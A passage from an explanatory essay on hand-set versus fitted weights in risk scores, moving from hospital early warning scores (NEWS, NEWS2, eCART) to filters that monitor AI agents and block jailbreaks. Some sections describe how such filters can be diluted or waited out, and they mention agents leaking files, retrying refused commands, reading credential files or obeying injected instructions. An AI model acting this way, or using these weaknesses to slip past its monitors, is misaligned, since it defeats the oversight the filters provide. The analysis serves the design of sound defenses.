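Equal weights predicted better than the experts in every study, and better than fitted weights in the two small ones. In the largest, the psychiatric study, fitted weights did clearly better, explaining nearly twice as much of the variation as equal weights. That study had 78 cases per signal, and Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need as many as 15 or 20 per signal before they do better than equal ones.

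Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, also drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each example, fixing only the direction of each signal so that more of it always meant a higher prediction. The experts' opinions about how much each signal should count turned out to add very little. On average, the random weights did about as well as weights inferred from the experts' judgments, and in the Oregon study they did much better (0.39 against 0.25).

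For Dawes, the skill lies in choosing what to measure, and after that, adding up the measurements is usually enough. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features, and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients would live, but a regression on the features the same doctors had recorded did.

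The reason is that different weighted sums of the same signals usually rank cases in similar ways. Take two signals, X and Y, on the same scale and with a correlation of *r*. One score is X + 2Y and the other is 2X + Y, so the designers disagree completely about which signal matters more. The correlation between their scores is

$$\frac{4+5r}{5+4r}.$$

If the signals are unrelated, this is 0.80. If *r* is 0.5, it rises to 0.93. But if *r* is −0.5, it falls to 0.50, and at −0.8 the two scores have nothing to do with each other. Crude weights are therefore safest when the danger signs tend to occur together, and they become risky when one sign makes another less likely. (Signals that occur together can also make a score count the same evidence twice, which the next section covers.)

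AI filters can easily include signals that are risky to weight by hand. Email and website uploads may rarely appear together among leaks, because an agent that leaks a file by email has no need to upload it as well. It can also be unclear whether a signal should raise or lower the risk score. An agent that retries a refused command may be trying to get around a restriction, or the command may have failed because of a typo.

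Dawes's equal weights apply to signals that the researcher has first put on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation. For a yes-or-no signal, the standard deviation depends on how common the signal is. It is 0.5 for a signal that appears in half of all cases, but about 0.1 for one that appears in 1%, so equal weighting would give the rare signal five times as many points. A filter that adds one point for each signal on a list uses a different method, which this evidence doesn't directly support.

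The most serious limit for a filter is the use of correlation to judge success. Critics objected at the time that some mistakes do more harm than others. Dawes replied that most decisions involve picking the best few from a group, which requires only a good ranking. His reply holds for a team that reviews the 50 highest-scoring sessions each day, but it is less convincing for a filter that has to allow or block each request as it arrives.

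Even for ranking, weights that hardly affect average performance can change who gets blocked. Two scores can correlate highly over all cases and still disagree widely about the highest-scoring ones, which are the cases a filter blocks. Suppose X and Y are unrelated and follow a bell curve, so that the two scores above have a correlation of 0.80. If each score flags its top 1% of cases, fewer than four in ten of the cases flagged by one are also flagged by the other.

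### NEWS against machine learning

Hospitals now have enough data to test whether better weights and models beat a score like NEWS. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson et al., 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven Health campuses between 2019 and 2023. The outcome was death on a ward or direct transfer from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. It occurred in 16,693 stays (4.6%).

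MEWS, NEWS and NEWS2 were point scores, and the other three were commercial products. The Epic Deterioration Index comes from Epic, whose patient-record software covered 48% of American acute hospital beds in 2022. The Rothman Index is an older product. eCART uses gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees and can learn that a signal matters more when another is present.

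To compare false alarms fairly, the researchers set each score's threshold to match the sensitivity of NEWS at 5 points as closely as possible.

| Score | Kind of score | AUROC | Sensitivity at matched threshold | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Machine learning | 0.895 | 52.2% | 17.3% |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 50.1% | 8.7% |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 51.5% | 9.5% |
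| Rothman Index | Commercial model | 0.828 | 51.2% | 6.9% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Commercial model | 0.808 | 50.7% | 6.3% |
| MEWS | Points | 0.757 | 43.7% | 8.2% |

NEWS had a higher AUROC than Epic's index at all seven campuses. At these thresholds, NEWS raised between nine and ten false alerts for each correct one, Epic's index raised about 15, and eCART raised fewer than five. The two older point scores are both hand-weighted, but MEWS had the lowest AUROC and NEWS did well, so hand-weighting alone does not determine how well a score performs.

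Over whole hospital stays, NEWS at 5 points flagged 115,301 patients and caught 14,055 of the 16,693 who deteriorated. eCART caught 66 fewer of them but flagged 41,540 fewer patients overall. The first NEWS alert came earlier, a median of 31 hours before the event, compared with 22 for eCART. At the higher threshold, which the researchers matched to NEWS at 7, the median was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS and 1 for Epic's index.

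*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* discloses that two of its authors had a financial interest in the winner, eCART. Edelson owned equity in AgileMD, the company behind it, and both Edelson and Churpek receive royalties from a patent on it. Epic's index is a competing product, so this interest is also a reason for caution about its poor result. Two of three earlier studies by other universities seemed to find the opposite, with Epic's index ahead of NEWS, though they defined deterioration differently. Clinicians could also see the Epic and Rothman scores during the study, and prompt treatment may have prevented some of the events that those scores predicted. This is less of a worry because results were similar at campuses with and without mobile alerts.

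We can't tell from the comparison how much of eCART's lead came from better weights, because eCART also uses dozens of extra inputs. These include the highest breathing rate and lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours, so it can pick up a fall in pressure that a NEWS band hides. A later study, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea. It included an older version of eCART that was an ordinary logistic regression, and tested it on 1.77 million admissions to 21 hospitals that had played no part in building it.

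The regression had an AUROC of 0.775, and NEWS had 0.766. NEWS scored higher in one of the three health systems, 0.808 to 0.754, and the regression scored higher in another, 0.812 to 0.744. The new, tree-based version reached 0.834 overall. Many of the same people worked on both eCART studies, but their financial interests wouldn't encourage a near tie between NEWS and their own earlier product. Fitting weights on data from some hospitals brought almost no improvement on average at other hospitals. The larger improvement came with a different kind of model, more information about trends, and more recent data.

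### Weights that express severity

A designer may also want the points to reflect how bad an event would be rather than how likely it is. *Beyond Accuracy* (Doshi, 2026) describes such a score for medical advice written by language models. The score is based on phrases in six categories, including treatment instructions, doses, and appeals to seek urgent care. Each phrase has its own weight. The score is the sum of the weights of the phrases present, divided by $1 + \log(1 + \text{length})$ so that long answers don't score high merely for being long.

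Doshi set the weights by hand and says they express relative severity, not calibrated estimates of harm. Advice against seeing a doctor, for example, gets more weight than a general expression of urgency. A regression on harmful outcomes wouldn't produce such weights, because they reflect a view about which mistakes are worse. Dawes describes a similar problem in Denver, where officials couldn't agree how to weigh a police bullet's stopping power against the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Researchers gave the three equal weight, and the city council accepted the bullet with the best overall score.

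Treating a severity score as a prediction causes problems. Doshi tested the score on answers to 200 invented patient questions. The largest of three related models used urgent language in 33.5% of its answers and the middle one in 2%, which raises the larger model's score. But one of the sample questions comes from a patient with hours of chest tightness and shortness of breath, and "go to the emergency room" is probably the right answer. This signal can point in the wrong direction, so Dawes's argument for crude weights doesn't apply. Doshi says the score is for comparing models, not for setting a deployment threshold, so a developer who used it to block answers would be ignoring that advice.

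### A fitted score for agents

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) fitted the weights in *NEXUS* instead of setting them by hand. NEXUS checks an AI agent's plan before the agent uses any tools. Its logistic regression uses nine signals: the number of steps, the total cost, the number of different kinds of tool, separate counts of file, database and network steps, and whether any step is irreversible, touches sensitive data or deletes something. NEXUS also has nine hand-written rules that check for specific violations and label each one low, medium, high or critical.

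On 128 test plans, the rules had an F1 of 0.949 and the fitted score alone had an F1 of 0.549. (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and is 1 only if both are perfect.) Much of the gap seems to come from the threshold rather than the fitted weights. The fitted score counted a plan as unsafe only at a probability of 0.70 or more, so it caught 38% of the unsafe plans, with no false alarms. In the same paper, a reproduction of the nine-signal regression as an ordinary yes-or-no classifier had the same F1 as the rules, 0.949.

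NEXUS uses the fitted score more narrowly. If exactly one critical rule fires, the system blocks the plan when the fitted score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user to confirm it. This moved 35 of the 128 plans from "confirm" to "block", all correctly according to the benchmark's labels, and raised the share of plans that got the right response from 37% to 64%. It seems sensible that people decided how serious each violation was, while the regression helped to set how much confidence was needed to refuse a plan outright.

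The evidence for it is still thin. Hossain and colleagues generated all the cases from nine templates, and about four in five of the test plans were unsafe, far more than in normal use. They report 428 cases, but their split of 300 for training, 63 for choosing thresholds and 128 for testing adds up to 491. Since 300 and 128 make 428, the test set may include the 63 cases they used to compare thresholds.

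A fitted score also reflects the quirks of the data it was fitted to. On R-Judge, a benchmark that other researchers built, NEXUS had an F1 of 0.848 with weights fitted to the templates and 0.892 with weights fitted to R-Judge itself.

### When hand weights are defensible

The best reason to set weights by hand is a shortage of true events. Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 cases per signal comes from outcomes like grades, where every case is informative. When the outcome is rare, statisticians count true events per signal instead, because even a million harmless sessions provide little information about what misbehavior looks like. Among the early warning studies for which Gerry and colleagues could calculate this ratio, half had at least 52 patients with the outcome for each candidate signal, but the lowest had one.

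Most AI developers are probably nearer the bottom of that range. Anthropic's test of its filter for coding agents used 52 real incidents. A nine-signal score would have fewer than six incidents per signal from that set, and would need 135 to have 15 per signal. If one session in a thousand contained misbehavior, a team would need to review about 135,000 randomly chosen sessions to find that many. Generating artificial incidents is quicker, but as with NEXUS, the weights may then fit the generator's incidents rather than real ones.

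With so few events, weights that experts choose are reasonable if everyone agrees on the direction of each signal and nobody reads the total as a probability. They are also reasonable when they are meant to express severity, however much data there is. They are harder to defend once a team has hundreds of confirmed incidents and still uses its first guesses. A statistician can make the change gradually by starting from the hand-set weights and giving the data more influence as incidents accumulate.

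Until then, a designer can find out which decisions depend on a disputed weight. In the invented agent score from earlier, reading a credential file is worth 3 points and the threshold is 4. Suppose a colleague thinks reading the file should be worth 2. Of the 32 possible combinations of signals, the change would drop only two below the threshold: a credential file plus outside text with instructions for an AI, and a credential file plus a retry after a refusal. The second combination occurred in the engineer's harmless repair job. The designer and the colleague can read the sessions with those two combinations instead of arguing about the number.

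## How points combine

The designer and the colleague disagreed about how many points a signal deserves, but both took for granted that the points should be added. Adding them relies on the assumption that a signal contributes the same amount whatever else is present. In the invented agent score, a retry after a refusal is worth 1 point whether the session is otherwise quiet or the agent has also opened a credential file.

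### When adding is exactly right

A signal's likelihood ratio (LR) is the chance of seeing it in a true event divided by the chance of seeing it in a harmless case. Suppose the signals are independent given the outcome. This means that among true events, one signal makes another neither more nor less likely, and that the same holds among harmless cases. Bayes' theorem then says that the likelihood ratios multiply:

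$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \dots \times LR_k.$$

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\log(\text{odds after}) = \log(\text{odds before}) + \log LR_1 + \log LR_2 + \dots + \log LR_k.$$

A score whose points are proportional to these logarithms therefore combines the evidence exactly.

Alan Turing explained the method to codebreakers during the Second World War, in a paper later typeset as *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015). His example is a man who has died, perhaps of heart failure, though he admits that the figures are probably quite wrong. He measures evidence in decibans, and the number of decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

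| What we know about the man | Chance if heart failure | Chance if another cause | Likelihood ratio | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.67 | 4.3 |
| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 10.0 |
| **All three** | | | **64** | **18.1** |

Turing supposes that one man in five dies of heart failure, so the odds start at 1 to 4, or −6.0 decibans. Adding 18.1 gives 12.1 decibans, or odds of 16 to 1.

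The absence of a signal is also evidence. A bedroom upstairs would have a likelihood ratio of 0.53 (1/2 divided by 19/20), or −2.8 decibans. A point score gives an absent signal zero points, so the exact score for a ground-floor bedroom is 12.8, the difference between 10 decibans for a bedroom on the ground floor and −2.8 for one upstairs. The threshold then has to rise by 2.8 to compensate. If a signal is rare even among true events, its absence is very weak evidence, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for its presence is close enough.

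Two pieces of evidence can be related and still meet the independence condition, as long as they are unrelated once the outcome is known. Salinas and Stanford (2024), in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, use the example of Carol, who is more often home after 6 pm, and her dog, which barks mostly when she is out. The hour and the barking are related because the dog barks less in the evening. But anyone who already knows whether Carol is home learns nothing more about the barking from the hour. The evening hour and the dog's silence therefore count as separate evidence that she is home. Each alone raises the chance from 40% to 60%, and together they raise it to 77%.

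A fast pulse and fast breathing often occur together on a ward because serious illness causes both, and that alone doesn't make it wrong to add their points. Adding them becomes a problem if the two also occur together in patients who are well, as they would in someone who has just climbed the stairs.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose that 1% of sessions contain misbehavior and that a signal has a likelihood ratio of 10. Seeing the signal raises the chance of misbehavior to 9.2%. If the designer adds a second rule that fires in exactly the same sessions, the rule provides no new information, but its points still count toward the score. The score then treats the two signals together as having a likelihood ratio of 100, which would put the chance at 50%.

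Real signals usually overlap only in part. The correct multiplier for a second signal is its likelihood ratio among cases that already have the first:

$$\frac{P(\text{signal 2} \mid \text{signal 1, true event})}{P(\text{signal 2} \mid \text{signal 1, harmless})}.$$

If one sign exactly duplicates another, its likelihood ratio is 1 once the other is known. In the engineer's harmless repair job, the agent opened the credential file and retried a refused command. If retries occur in 20% of misbehaving sessions and 4% of harmless ones, a retry has a likelihood ratio of 5. But if systems often refuse the first attempt to open a credential file, then among sessions where the agent opened one, retries might occur in 50% of the misbehaving sessions and 40% of the harmless ones. The retry then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 and hardly deserves a point, yet the point it received triggered the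 false alarm.

Adding points can also underweight a combination. In the session that the invented score missed, the agent read a web page with hidden instructions (1 point) and sent a customer file to an unlisted address (2 points). Either could easily happen in honest work, but one after the other they look like a successful attack, which a total of 3 doesn't reflect. The designer could add extra points when both occur, which statisticians call an interaction.

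A regression handles duplicate signals better than a person who judges each signal separately, because it estimates all the coefficients together and doesn't give two identical signals full weight each. It still leaves out interactions between signals unless someone adds terms for them.

Merging the overlapping signals is another remedy, but it isn't always possible. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* gives the example of a painful, swollen, red knee. All three signs come from one inflamed joint, so counting them separately overstates the evidence for arthritis. But a slipped disc can cause knee pain without swelling or redness, and a program that merged the three signs would lose that distinction. Overlap is simpler to handle in a list of phrases. Corll sorts suspicious phrases into categories and counts each category once per message, so several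 wordings of the same instruction add no more points than one wording would.

### Exchange rates

Adding points also lets several small signals count as much as a large one, and the point values determine how many it takes. In the agent score from Palo Alto Networks, a critical risk adds 100 points and a low one adds 10, so ten different low risks equal one critical risk. An agent with fifteen low risks has 150 points and is labeled "critical", while an agent with a single critical risk has 100 and is labeled "high". An operator who works down from the top label would look at the agent with fifteen low risks first.

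Whether ten small scores should equal one very large one depends on what the points mean. If they were logarithms of likelihood ratios, data could settle the question. For example, ten independent signals that each multiply the odds by 1.5 would together multiply them by 58. But Palo Alto Networks says its labels indicate potential impact, so equating the scores is a judgment that ten small harms are as bad as one very large one.

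In NEWS, one reading worth 3 points adds as much to the total as three readings worth 1 point each. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, using 942,887 sets of vital signs from one English hospital trust. The results were good for points that people chose. Among sets with a total of 3 or 4, the risk of death, cardiac arrest or unplanned intensive care within 24 hours was somewhat higher when a single reading scored 3, but the difference was not statistically significant. The risk roughly doubled with each extra point on the total.

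Staff don't necessarily weigh abnormal values the way the score does. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* found that, in a hospital respiratory unit, one extreme value tended to make escalation more likely than several mildly abnormal ones did.

A designer can also cap how much weak signals contribute to the score. In *FinHarness*, the filter for finance agents, a sudden jump to a more powerful request and a pushy closing demand can together add at most 0.30. The filter marks a session unsafe at 0.5, so these two signals can't reach that threshold without a stronger one.

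### Sum, average or maximum

A conversation or a working session produces a series of scores, and the filter has to combine them into one. Suppose each suspicious message scores 0.5, the others score 0, and the filter blocks at 0.7.

| Invented conversation | Sum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four messages, one suspicious | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| Four messages, all suspicious | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
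| Forty messages, two suspicious | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

The sum catches the persistent user, but it also blocks the long conversation with two stray phrases, because a sum can only grow. The average and the maximum block none of the three conversations. The maximum is the same in all of them, and a user can lower the average by adding harmless messages.

Palo Alto Networks scores an agent that coordinates other agents by adding the average score of its child agents to its own points. A coordinator with no points of its own and a single child agent at 150 is rated critical. Adding nine child agents that score 0 lowers the coordinator's score to 15, which is rated low, even though the dangerous agent is still there.

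For a whole platform, the company uses a weighted average in which a critical agent counts 64 times as much as a low-risk one. Its documentation gives the example of two critical agents that average 180 points, among 300 agents with 10 points each. It reports a platform score of 141.6, or "high". That is an arithmetic error. The formula gives

$$\frac{2 \times 180 \times 64 + 300 \times 10}{2 \times 64 + 300} = \frac{26{,}040}{428} = 60.8,$$

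which is "medium". Even with such lopsided weights, enough harmless agents can hide two critical ones.

Some hospitals have used something like the maximum in single-parameter systems, where staff call for help when any one vital sign is extreme. The Royal College of Physicians cites systematic reviews in which summed scores identified deteriorating patients better than single-parameter systems did. Summed scores don't always do better, however. In 1,586 emergency patients, *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* found that NEWS2 thresholds and a single-parameter system both predicted poorly, with AUROCs below 0.7.

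A patient's highest total over time can be very informative. *Prognostic value of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS2) and component physiology* followed hospital patients with COVID-19. Of those whose first NEWS2 total was 0 to 2, 19% died, compared with 4% of those whose highest total was 0 to 2. But nobody knows a patient's highest total until the stay is over, so much of this advantage comes from hindsight.

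For AI conversations, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, combined two signs of a jailbreak. One is a trained classifier's probability of a jailbreak, on a log scale, and the other is how much a message or reply differs from ordinary harmless text. In early experiments they tried the sum, the minimum, the maximum and other weightings, and found that an equally weighted sum worked well. Equal weights are a convenience, because the two signs have no common unit.

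Zhang and colleagues also tested rules that don't add points. Each sign gets its own threshold, and the filter ends the conversation when either sign crosses its threshold, or only when both do. The "both" rule will catch at least 90% of attacks if each sign catches at least 95% on its own, because each sign then misses at most 5% and together they miss at most 10%. This holds however much the two signs overlap, so the rule doesn't assume that they are independent. It does assume that new attacks resemble the ones the researchers used to set the thresholds.

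### Corll's score for whole conversations

Corll's proxy filter, which appeared earlier as a list of phrases with points, has a more elaborate formula for whole conversations. It began with the failure of a weighted average in which later messages count up to twice as much as the first. If every message has the same score $s$, then whatever the weights $w_i$,

$$\frac{\sum w_i s}{\sum w_i} = \frac{s\sum w_i}{\sum w_i} = s.$$

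If a filter averages the scores of a user's messages, someone who tries to switch the model into "developer mode" twenty times in a row gets 0.5, the same score as for one attempt. An average can't exceed its highest value, so a threshold of 0.7 never blocks this user. Corll wrote nine test attacks and scored them this way. In five, every user message matched a suspicious pattern, and all five scored between 0.3 and 0.5.

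The replacement starts from the worst message and adds to it:

$$\text{score} = \text{peak} + 0.45 \times \frac{\text{suspicious messages}}{\text{all messages}} + 0.15 \times (\text{categories} - 1) + \text{bonuses}.$$

The peak is the highest score of any message, and the category term is zero if fewer than two categories appear. The formula adds 0.2 if scores rise over at least the last three messages. It also adds 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same long message. The total is capped at 1.

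Take a conversation of four messages. The first and third are harmless, the second claims that an administrator has approved the request (0.3), and the fourth orders the model into developer mode (0.5). The score is

$$0.5 + 0.45 \times \frac{2}{4} + 0.15 \times (2 - 1) = 0.875,$$

so the filter blocks it. The weighted average would have been 0.23. The three conversations in the table above would score 0.61, 0.95 and 0.52 if all their suspicious messages came from one category. Only the persistent user gets blocked, which is what Corll wanted.

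The persistence term is also an average, though, and has some of the same faults. Two suspicious messages out of two score the same as twenty out of twenty. Harmless messages also lower the total. An order to switch modes plus one ordinary message scores 0.725, which is enough for a block, but a second ordinary message lowers the score to 0.65. A live proxy would check the conversation at its second message, whereas nearly all the harmless test conversations had at least three messages from the user. The bonus for repeated messages equals the threshold, so by the published formula someone who pastes in slightly revised drafts of an essay could be blocked without using any suspicious phrases.

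The sensitivity of 90.8% and false-positive rate of 1.20% reported earlier depend heavily on how Corll built the attacks. A program assembled all but nine of the 588 attack conversations from suspicious sentences. Of these, 179 repeated one category, 300 combined several, and 100 grew more suspicious after a harmless opening. Corll also made 60 conversations with one suspicious message among three or four ordinary ones and labeled them harmless. The filter allowed all 60. In effect, the labels defined an attack as something persistent, and the formula raises the score for persistence, so the test couldn't show whether persistence separates attackers from other users.

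The final figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Corll says they come from the fifth of the data not used for tuning, but the reported counts, 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, are those of the whole collection, and the chart of the tuning results gives the same numbers.

The 54 attacks that got through show this dilution. Of these, 39 used a single category worth 0.3 and included some messages that didn't match. Such a conversation reaches 0.7 only if at least eight of every nine messages are suspicious, so if it has eight messages or fewer, one harmless message keeps it below 0.7. The other 15 opened with harmless messages, which lowered the share of suspicious ones.

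### Why one small change caught 73 more attacks

Corll varied the persistence factor, which is 0.45 in the final formula, from 0.15 to 0.65 in steps of 0.025. Most steps changed the results little. But raising the factor from 0.375 to 0.400 increased sensitivity from 77.4% to 89.8%, which means about 73 more attacks were detected, while the false-positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%.

Corll calls this a phase transition, and simple arithmetic explains it. If every message in a conversation comes from the same 0.3 category, the score is 0.3 plus the persistence factor. A factor of 0.375 gives 0.675, just under the threshold, and a factor of 0.400 gives exactly 0.700, which triggers a block. All conversations of this type have the same score, so they all cross the threshold at the same factor.

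A continuous model spreads cases across many values, but a score with a handful of weights puts them at a few totals. Changing a weight or the threshold then has no effect until it changes the result for every case at one of those totals. NEWS readings also cluster, with 15.1% of all readings in Jarvis and colleagues' data totalling 3 or 4. The size of Corll's jump is weak evidence about real attacks, because it depends on how many one-category conversations the program happened to produce. Real attackers would vary more, and a well-informed one could keep their total below the threshold.

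A designer can look for such jumps before they cause trouble by listing the most common totals and counting the cases just below the threshold. Corll's choice of 0.45 leaves a margin of 0.05 above the jump. Raising the value further brings smaller gains in sensitivity and a larger increase in false positives. At 0.6, sensitivity reaches 95.9% and the false-positive rate rises to 1.51%.

### When one sign is enough

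The working party behind NEWS let a score of 3 on any one vital sign trigger an urgent review because it worried that a patient with one very abnormal reading and nothing else wrong could have a total too low to prompt one. Jarvis and colleagues describe this as a pragmatic consensus decision. The points came from a score designed so that the total would predict death, and a single 3 was not designed to indicate danger by itself.

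If staff at the Portsmouth hospitals called a doctor only for totals of 5 or more, they would make 220 calls a day. Adding the single-sign rule would raise that to 307, an increase of 40%. The number of deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned intensive care admissions with an alert in the previous 24 hours would rise by 3%, from 2.99 to 3.08 a day. That is roughly a thousand extra calls for each additional event with an alert, compared with about 74 calls per event for the total alone.

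A single measurement that scores 3 usually isn't very dangerous. Patients whose total of 3 came from one measurement had about a quarter of the odds of a bad outcome that patients with a total of 5 had. Among the single measurements that score 3, only a temperature of 35.0°C or below carried a significantly higher risk than a total of 5, and only for cardiac arrest. These figures may understate the danger, since staff could always call a doctor when they were worried, and one alarming reading may have worried them more than several mild ones. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that a single-sign rule should require more extreme values than the ones that now score 3.

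In NEWS2, the Royal College of Physicians kept the rule that a score of 3 on any single measure triggers a review, and extended it to new confusion, which now scores 3. The College's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) rates a single 3 as "low–medium" risk, below a total of 5 or 6, but specifies an urgent ward-based response for both.

A similar rule makes sense for an AI filter if one action is bad enough to justify a review regardless of context. ClawSentry has rules that override its score in this way. In the invented agent score, deleting files outside the working folder adds 2 points, which is not enough to trigger a review by itself. A designer might reasonably make an exception for deleting the company's backups. The Portsmouth figures are a reason to limit such exceptions to a few extreme actions.

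### Totals that fade

A running total must also be able to fall, or every long session will eventually trigger an alert. NEWS2 avoids this problem by calculating a new score from each set of readings. *FinHarness* lets its session score fade gradually. After each user message, the session score is the larger of the new message's score and 0.7 times the previous session score.

A weak signal of 0.30 puts the session in the "uncertain" band, which starts at 0.25. After one quiet message the score falls to 0.21, and the warning disappears. After a coercive demand, which scores 0.85, the session stays "unsafe" for one quiet message (0.60) and "uncertain" for the next two (0.42 and 0.29). An attacker could wait for the score to fade, so three signals switch off the fading for the rest of the session: a reference to something that doesn't exist, a pretended test mode, and an invented approval code.

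Because the session score takes the larger of two numbers, weak signals don't build up in it. Ten messages that each score 0.30 leave it at 0.30. To catch persistent weak signals, a separate check adds up the risk scores of the agent's last five steps. If the total exceeds 1.0, a stronger and more expensive language model reviews the next action. Five steps at 0.22 each are enough to trigger this review, though none of them looks alarming alone.

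In the published test, this sum didn't distinguish attacks from ordinary work. It triggered a review by the stronger model on 20.3% of the steps in harmless cases and 19.8% of the steps in attacks. One reason is probably that every step gets some points for the kind of tool it uses. Ordinary writing tools score 0.55, so two legitimate updates in a row exceed the limit. Attacks also had fewer steps in which to accumulate risk, partly because the filter stopped some of them early. The sum still saved money, since it only decided which model did the review. But sending every step to the stronger model reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 15.0% to 8.4%, so the sum had been leaving some important steps to the weaker model.

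*THRD* (2026) does the opposite of fading. It adds a penalty when the risk score rises over three messages, and once it has refused a message, it refuses everything that follows. *THRD* argues that a later message, however innocent it looks, is probably part of the same attack, and that judging it afresh would give the attacker another chance. This stops attackers from getting through by waiting for the score to fade, but one false alarm ends the conversation for an honest user. As the paper states the condition, three equal scores also count as a rise, so a conversation with a steady score could incur the penalty too.

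The method's treatment of history is more appealing. It rates the current message from 1 to 5 and reduces the weight of earlier evidence from full to zero as that rating rises, so it judges an innocent-looking message by what came before it and an openly harmful one by its own content. No fixed set of points can do this, because the weight of the earlier evidence has to change with the latest message.

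### A second oxygen scale

NEWS2 adjusts for patients whose normal readings differ from other people's. Some people with chronic lung disease have hypercapnic respiratory failure, in which carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. Too much extra oxygen can harm them, so doctors aim for an oxygen saturation of 88–92%, a range that adds 2 or 3 points to other patients' scores. The Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) gives them a separate scale. The points below include the 2 that any patient gets for using extra oxygen.

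| Reading | Points on the usual scale | Points on the second scale |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, breathing air | 3 | 0 |
| 90%, on extra oxygen | 5 | 2 |
| 97%, on extra oxygen | 2 | 5 |

On the second scale, the points for saturation depend on the diagnosis and on whether the patient is receiving oxygen. This makes medical sense, but it means the score is no longer a simple sum. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* (Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the second scale improves prediction of death in hospital within 24 hours of a set of readings. It used data from 251,266 admissions to five hospitals in Oxfordshire and Portsmouth.

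| Patients | Admissions | AUROC, NEWS | AUROC, NEWS2 with second scale | Sensitivity at 5 points, NEWS | Sensitivity at 5 points, NEWS2 with second scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented hypercapnic failure | 1,394 | 0.862 | 0.841 | 90.7% | 80.9% |
| At risk of it | 48,898 | 0.881 | 0.860 | 78.5% | 73.2% |
| Neither | 202,094 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 72.0% | 73.5% |

The second scale didn't improve discrimination in any group. For patients with documented failure, it reduced the workload at 5 points by about 11% but missed more deaths. Pimentel and colleagues note that the College never explained how it arrived at the new bands.

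The largest group with a bad result is a slightly unfair test of NEWS2, because the College recommends the second scale only for patients with hypercapnic failure confirmed by a blood test who also need extra oxygen. Most of the 48,898 patients were only at risk of such failure. The scale is also meant to discourage staff from giving these patients too much oxygen, and a study of how well scores predict death can't show whether it does.

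Pimentel and colleagues included the remaining patients, none of whom should be on the second scale, to see what happens when staff choose the wrong scale. Sensitivity hardly changed, but the workload could double. A filter that scored security researchers on a gentler scale than other users would also depend on putting each account in the right group, and some people would have a motive to get into the wrong one.

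## Ranking cases versus stating their risk

The comparison of NEWS and NEWS2 relied mainly on the AUROC, which measures discrimination, or how well a score ranks true events above harmless cases. The AUROC depends only on the order of the cases, so doubling every total leaves it unchanged. A score can therefore rank cases well and still give badly wrong estimates of their risk. Calibration is how closely those estimates match the actual rate of events.

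### The same order, different risks

Suppose two filters assign a risk of misbehavior to each of the same 1,000 agent sessions, and filter B's odds are always nine times filter A's.

| Sessions (invented example) | Risk stated by filter A | Risk stated by filter B | Sessions with misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1% | 8.3% | 9 |
| 90 | 10% | 50% | 9 |
| 10 | 50% | 90% | 5 |

Both filters put the sessions in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 0.77. But filter A's stated risks add up to 23, the actual number of sessions with misbehavior, while filter B's add up to 129. A team that reviews every session with a stated risk of at least 20% would read 10 sessions with filter A and 100 with filter B.

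*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, that estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. In a test on 2 million British patients, their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Choosing the model with the higher AUROC would therefore have led to nearly twice as many men being selected for treatment. Even so, medical researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination.

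### Why a total is not a probability

People can check a probability against outcomes. Among many cases with a stated risk of 0.7, the event should occur in about seven in ten. A total of 0.7 on Corll's proxy filter doesn't imply any such rate, because it is a sum of points that Corll chose for suspicious phrases. Capping the total at 1 makes it look like a probability, but the same case would total 7 on a scale ten times as large.

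Risk isn't proportional to points either. Jarvis and colleagues found that risk roughly doubled with each extra point of NEWS. If that held across the whole scale, a total of 6 would carry eight times the risk of a total of 3. The risk at a total of 6 also depends on which outcome is being predicted and over what period, since more patients die within a month than within a day.

Scores from trained classifiers can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's moderation service gives each text or image a score from 0 to 1 for each kind of harm. *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a forum post, quotes earlier documentation that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities." In another post, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer describes an image that the service flagged for violence with a score of only 0.35. The flag makes sense if 0.35 is a position on a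 scale and the threshold for violence is below it, but it would seem odd if 0.35 meant a 35% chance.

### When a filter needs a probability

Ranking is enough for a team that reviews a fixed number of sessions each day. A filter with a single threshold doesn't need probabilities either, if its developer chose the threshold by counting hits and false alarms on labeled cases.

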